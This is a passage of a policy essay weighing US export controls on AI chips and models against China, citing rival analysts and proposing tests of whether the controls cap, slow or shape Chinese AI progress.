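The cost may instead come from customers insuring themselves against losing access. Suppose the French bank spends $10 million a year on an American model. After June it keeps the contract but moves a fifth of the work to an open-weight model, so that it always has a tested replacement. The American developer loses $2 million a year. A second threat would worry the bank less than the first did, because it could move the rest of its work much faster.

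Tang and Tran similarly argue that each new condition on chip sales to China gives the buyer another reason to build its own supply, and may shorten the period of dependence "that gives those controls leverage in the first place". A country that wants lasting leverage should therefore rarely threaten to restrict access. The June order reduced this leverage in response to a jailbreak that, on Anthropic's evidence, revealed nothing that other models could not find.

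### The case for denial and the case against it

Supporters of tighter controls point out that earlier ones had large gaps. Chinese labs could rent chips they were not allowed to buy and copy the abilities of models they were not allowed to use. Anthropic therefore argues that the labs' progress does not show that export controls have failed. It says the controls would have held the labs back much more without these gaps, and that closing them should show how much controls can slow the labs.

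Events since September support this argument. After OpenAI and Anthropic improved their defenses and BIS restricted rented chips, people close to several Chinese labs reported or predicted delays. A few extra months can be valuable. They give time to repair software, and if AI speeds up AI research, the lead may grow during that time.

Even if the delay is temporary, supporters can justify the controls by showing that the months gained are worth more than the lost sales and goodwill. That is easier to show for limits on rented chips and distillation than for a shutdown that also cut off every ally.

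Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a hostile group could do real damage with a model like Mythos if its guardrails failed, and that export controls could be justifiable. But they think denying rivals technology does not work. They argue that three years of restrictions on chips did not open a lasting gap with China. They say the gap narrowed, and that the restrictions may have contributed by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper technology of their own and give it away.

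Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China will ever depend on American technology enough for a threat to succeed. Washington gained little influence by allowing some sales of H200s. Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying the chips, although they were better than the Chinese alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China doesn't put the race to the most powerful AI above everything else. It could equally mean that Beijing is willing to fall behind for a few years to escape American leverage.

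China has leverage as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals required for many advanced products. If Washington uses access to models as a weapon, Beijing can do the same with these metals, and a factory can't replace a missing metal as quickly as a translation company can replace a model.

The weak point in Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is its comparison over time. A gap can narrow even while controls slow a rival down, if the rival would have caught up faster without them. The report that Kimi K3 depended on rented Nvidia chips suggests that at least one leading Chinese lab succeeded because it still had American technology, not because it had learned to do without it. The argument also predates the delays of November.

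The opponents' argument about allies is much stronger, because the supporters' evidence does not address it. The reports from Moonshot and Z.ai show that losing rented chips and distilled answers hurts a rival, but that is no reason to cut off a French bank that was neither renting chips nor distilling answers.

### What would count as success?

Tang and Tran note that the United States has never decided whether its chip controls should cap China's abilities, slow their growth or influence the conditions under which they develop. The same uncertainty affects controls on models, and each aim needs a different test.

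A cap on the ability of Chinese models would succeed only if Chinese developers never reached the capped level. They trail American companies by three to nine months, so this is unrealistic for any level that American companies' released models have already reached. The cap would also fail once anyone published an open-weight model above it.

Slowing a rival is more realistic but harder to measure, since nobody can observe how fast the rival would have moved without the control. Chinese labs' lag behind American developers could grow because the Americans sped up, or shrink even though a control was working because a Chinese lab found a better method.

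Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai gives a rough test of the November rule. Moonshot rents chips abroad, while Z.ai has some Chinese chips of its own, and both face the same American defenses against distillation. If the rule works, Moonshot should fall further behind schedule than Z.ai. If both are equally late, the cause is more likely to be blocked distillation or ordinary engineering trouble. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 on its usual schedule, in early 2027, the rule has probably done little so far, although the company may have finished much of the training before the rule took effect.

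A delay also helps only if defenders use the time to repair weaknesses. Officials could check how many of the weaknesses Mythos found had been repaired by the time a foreign model could find them. If most had been, even a three-month lead has made people safer. If hospitals and banks had repaired very few, perhaps because they could not get access to Mythos themselves, the control has kept a tool from defenders and the delay has been largely wasted.

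If the aim is influence, the controls work if other countries change their behavior and keep using American models. An ally might, for example, agree to screen its own data centers in return for reliable access. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centers to companies on American blacklists, which suggests that pressure over chips can produce cooperation. For models, the best evidence would be what foreign customers do when their current contracts expire, including whether the French bank renews, how much of its work it keeps on the American model, and how much it pays to have a replacement ready.
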